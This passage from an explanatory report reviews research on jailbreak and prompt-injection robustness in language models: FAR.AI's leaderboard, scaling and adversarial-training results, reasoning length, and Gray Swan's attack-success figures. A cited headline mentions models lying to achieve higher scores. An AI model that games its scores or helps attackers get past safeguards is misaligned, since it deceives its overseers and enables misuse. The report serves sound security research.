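*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, gives the lower bound of $14,000. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attempts suggests that fewer than about four in 1,000 such combinations would work, compared with 63 in 1,000 for Grok 4.5. The expert's choices worked far more often than random ones on the two weaker models but never worked on the other two.

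Timm and colleagues fixed every attack in advance and left out methods that search for a weakness by querying the model repeatedly, which they note can be particularly effective against the most robust models. They tested only chat, not agents, and did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. They measured only how the models handled harmful requests, so the results do not show how many harmless ones the safeguards block. Blocked harmless requests would be the counterpart of the clean accuracy that robust image classifiers lose.

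The automatic graders may also have missed some jailbreaks. On 600 human-labeled examples, they missed 23.6% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed ones as successful. If the missed successes were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every request would score only about 76%, barely enough to count as universal.

These limits weaken the two zeros as evidence, but they do not explain the difference between the models. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Newer models were not always safer. The expert combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in the other four areas.

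Davies also found that the effort put into defenses mattered more than a model's general ability. In a contest his institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, models' scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. Before FAR.AI's test, his team needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

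When some models are better defended than others, an attacker refused by one can try another, so misuse depends largely on the least protected model that is capable enough to help.

### Does size make language models robust?

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tests used narrow tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether an email is spam, so a successful attack could be defined as clearly as in the image test.

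Without training against attacks, larger models were not reliably more robust. In judging whether film reviews were positive, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. In spam detection, one model did worse than another less than one-fiftieth its size. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) likewise found that robustness rose with size in the T5 family of models and mostly in the OPT family, but barely differed between two sizes of Llama.

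Adversarial training helped at every model size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5%. By comparison, AutoAttack fools the record CIFAR-10 network on 21% of the images that the network labels correctly without an attack. But the language tasks were easier, because they had two classes instead of ten and the attack could add only a short string of text. Accuracy on ordinary text usually held steady or improved during adversarial training, whereas image classifiers usually lose clean accuracy.

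Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation each side needs. If $D$ is the computation spent on adversarial training and $A$ is what an attacker must spend to keep succeeding 2% of the time, their results roughly follow

$$A \propto D^{s}, \qquad s < 1$$

If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a developer who used 100 times as much compute for training would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much. The attacker therefore had the advantage at every model size Howe and colleagues studied. The balance shifted towards the defender as models grew, and they suggest that defence could eventually take less compute than attack if this trend continued. Nobody has tested that at the size of today's leading models.

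The image scaling laws differ in that they hold the attack fixed and measure how much robustness extra training adds. On CIFAR-10 the gains shrink as robustness approaches a ceiling near 90%. Howe and colleagues saw no sign of a ceiling in their narrow tasks, but their models had a familiar weakness to attack text in a new position. Training partly protected the models, especially the larger ones, when the text was in a slightly different part of the prompt, but none reliably resisted it at the beginning.

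### Does longer reasoning help?

Some language models write out intermediate steps before answering, and their developers can let them reason for longer. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning makes two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more robust. They did not adversarially train the models for the tasks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

On tasks with one clearly correct answer, such as arithmetic with misleading text in the prompt, the attack success rate usually fell towards zero as reasoning increased. In a separate experiment, 40 people looked for prompts that made o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using:

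| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of attacks found at other levels (%) | 36 | 30 | 21 | 20 | 19 |

The highest level of reasoning roughly doubled the number of attempts the attacks needed but did not stop them. Longer reasoning also made little difference when an automated attacker rephrased requests for harmful information. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since the rephrased requests often sought information with legitimate uses and answering them might not break the rules. More reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule, but the developer still has to write the rule clearly.

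A model from the same family also classified images, including ones altered by up to 16/255, more accurately when it reasoned for longer. But the attackers had made the altered images to fool Google's Bard, not the model under test, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do in a test like AutoAttack. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) included attacks on images by an attacker with full access to the model. It found that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust, for example because of adversarial training. Reasoning therefore seems to add to such training rather than replace it.

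The benefit also depends on keeping the reasoning private. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning also made smaller models with public parameters more robust. When attackers could see the intermediate steps, however, it consistently made the models less robust.

### Is the image record a poor guide?

There is a good case that language models differ from image classifiers here, at least when they are hosted. Filters, account monitoring and fixes after an attack have no counterpart in the CIFAR-10 record. Reasoning has no counterpart there either, and it usually improves ordinary performance along with robustness, unlike adversarial training on images. Some progress has also been faster than the image record would suggest, such as the increase from 10 minutes to seven hours. The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode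 *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, who has researched adversarial robustness for a decade, as having been "fairly bearish" about such defences until recently.

The case is weaker for models with public parameters and for agents, where the attacker has more access or the operator has less control. Even for hosted models, the gains are narrow. Davies's team needed about five hours to get past one model's safeguards on biological weapons but only about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. The team had broken every model it had tried, and Davies expected attacks to grow more sophisticated as defences improved. Within a week of the leaderboard's release, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that developers' safeguards "are not robust".

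The history of image defences is more useful for deciding how to test language models than for estimating the size of their lag. Image defences repeatedly passed fixed tests and then failed against attacks designed for them, and FAR.AI's July test was a fixed one. The two models with no universal jailbreaks in that test may therefore be less secure than their scores suggest, though no adaptive test under the same conditions has shown this.

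Later results show the same wide spread. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports tests by Gray Swan in which prompts contained instructions meant to change a model's behaviour. The attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards on chemical weapons. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 50 tries for an even chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards, so success would depend largely on whether OpenAI noticed and blocked the account first.
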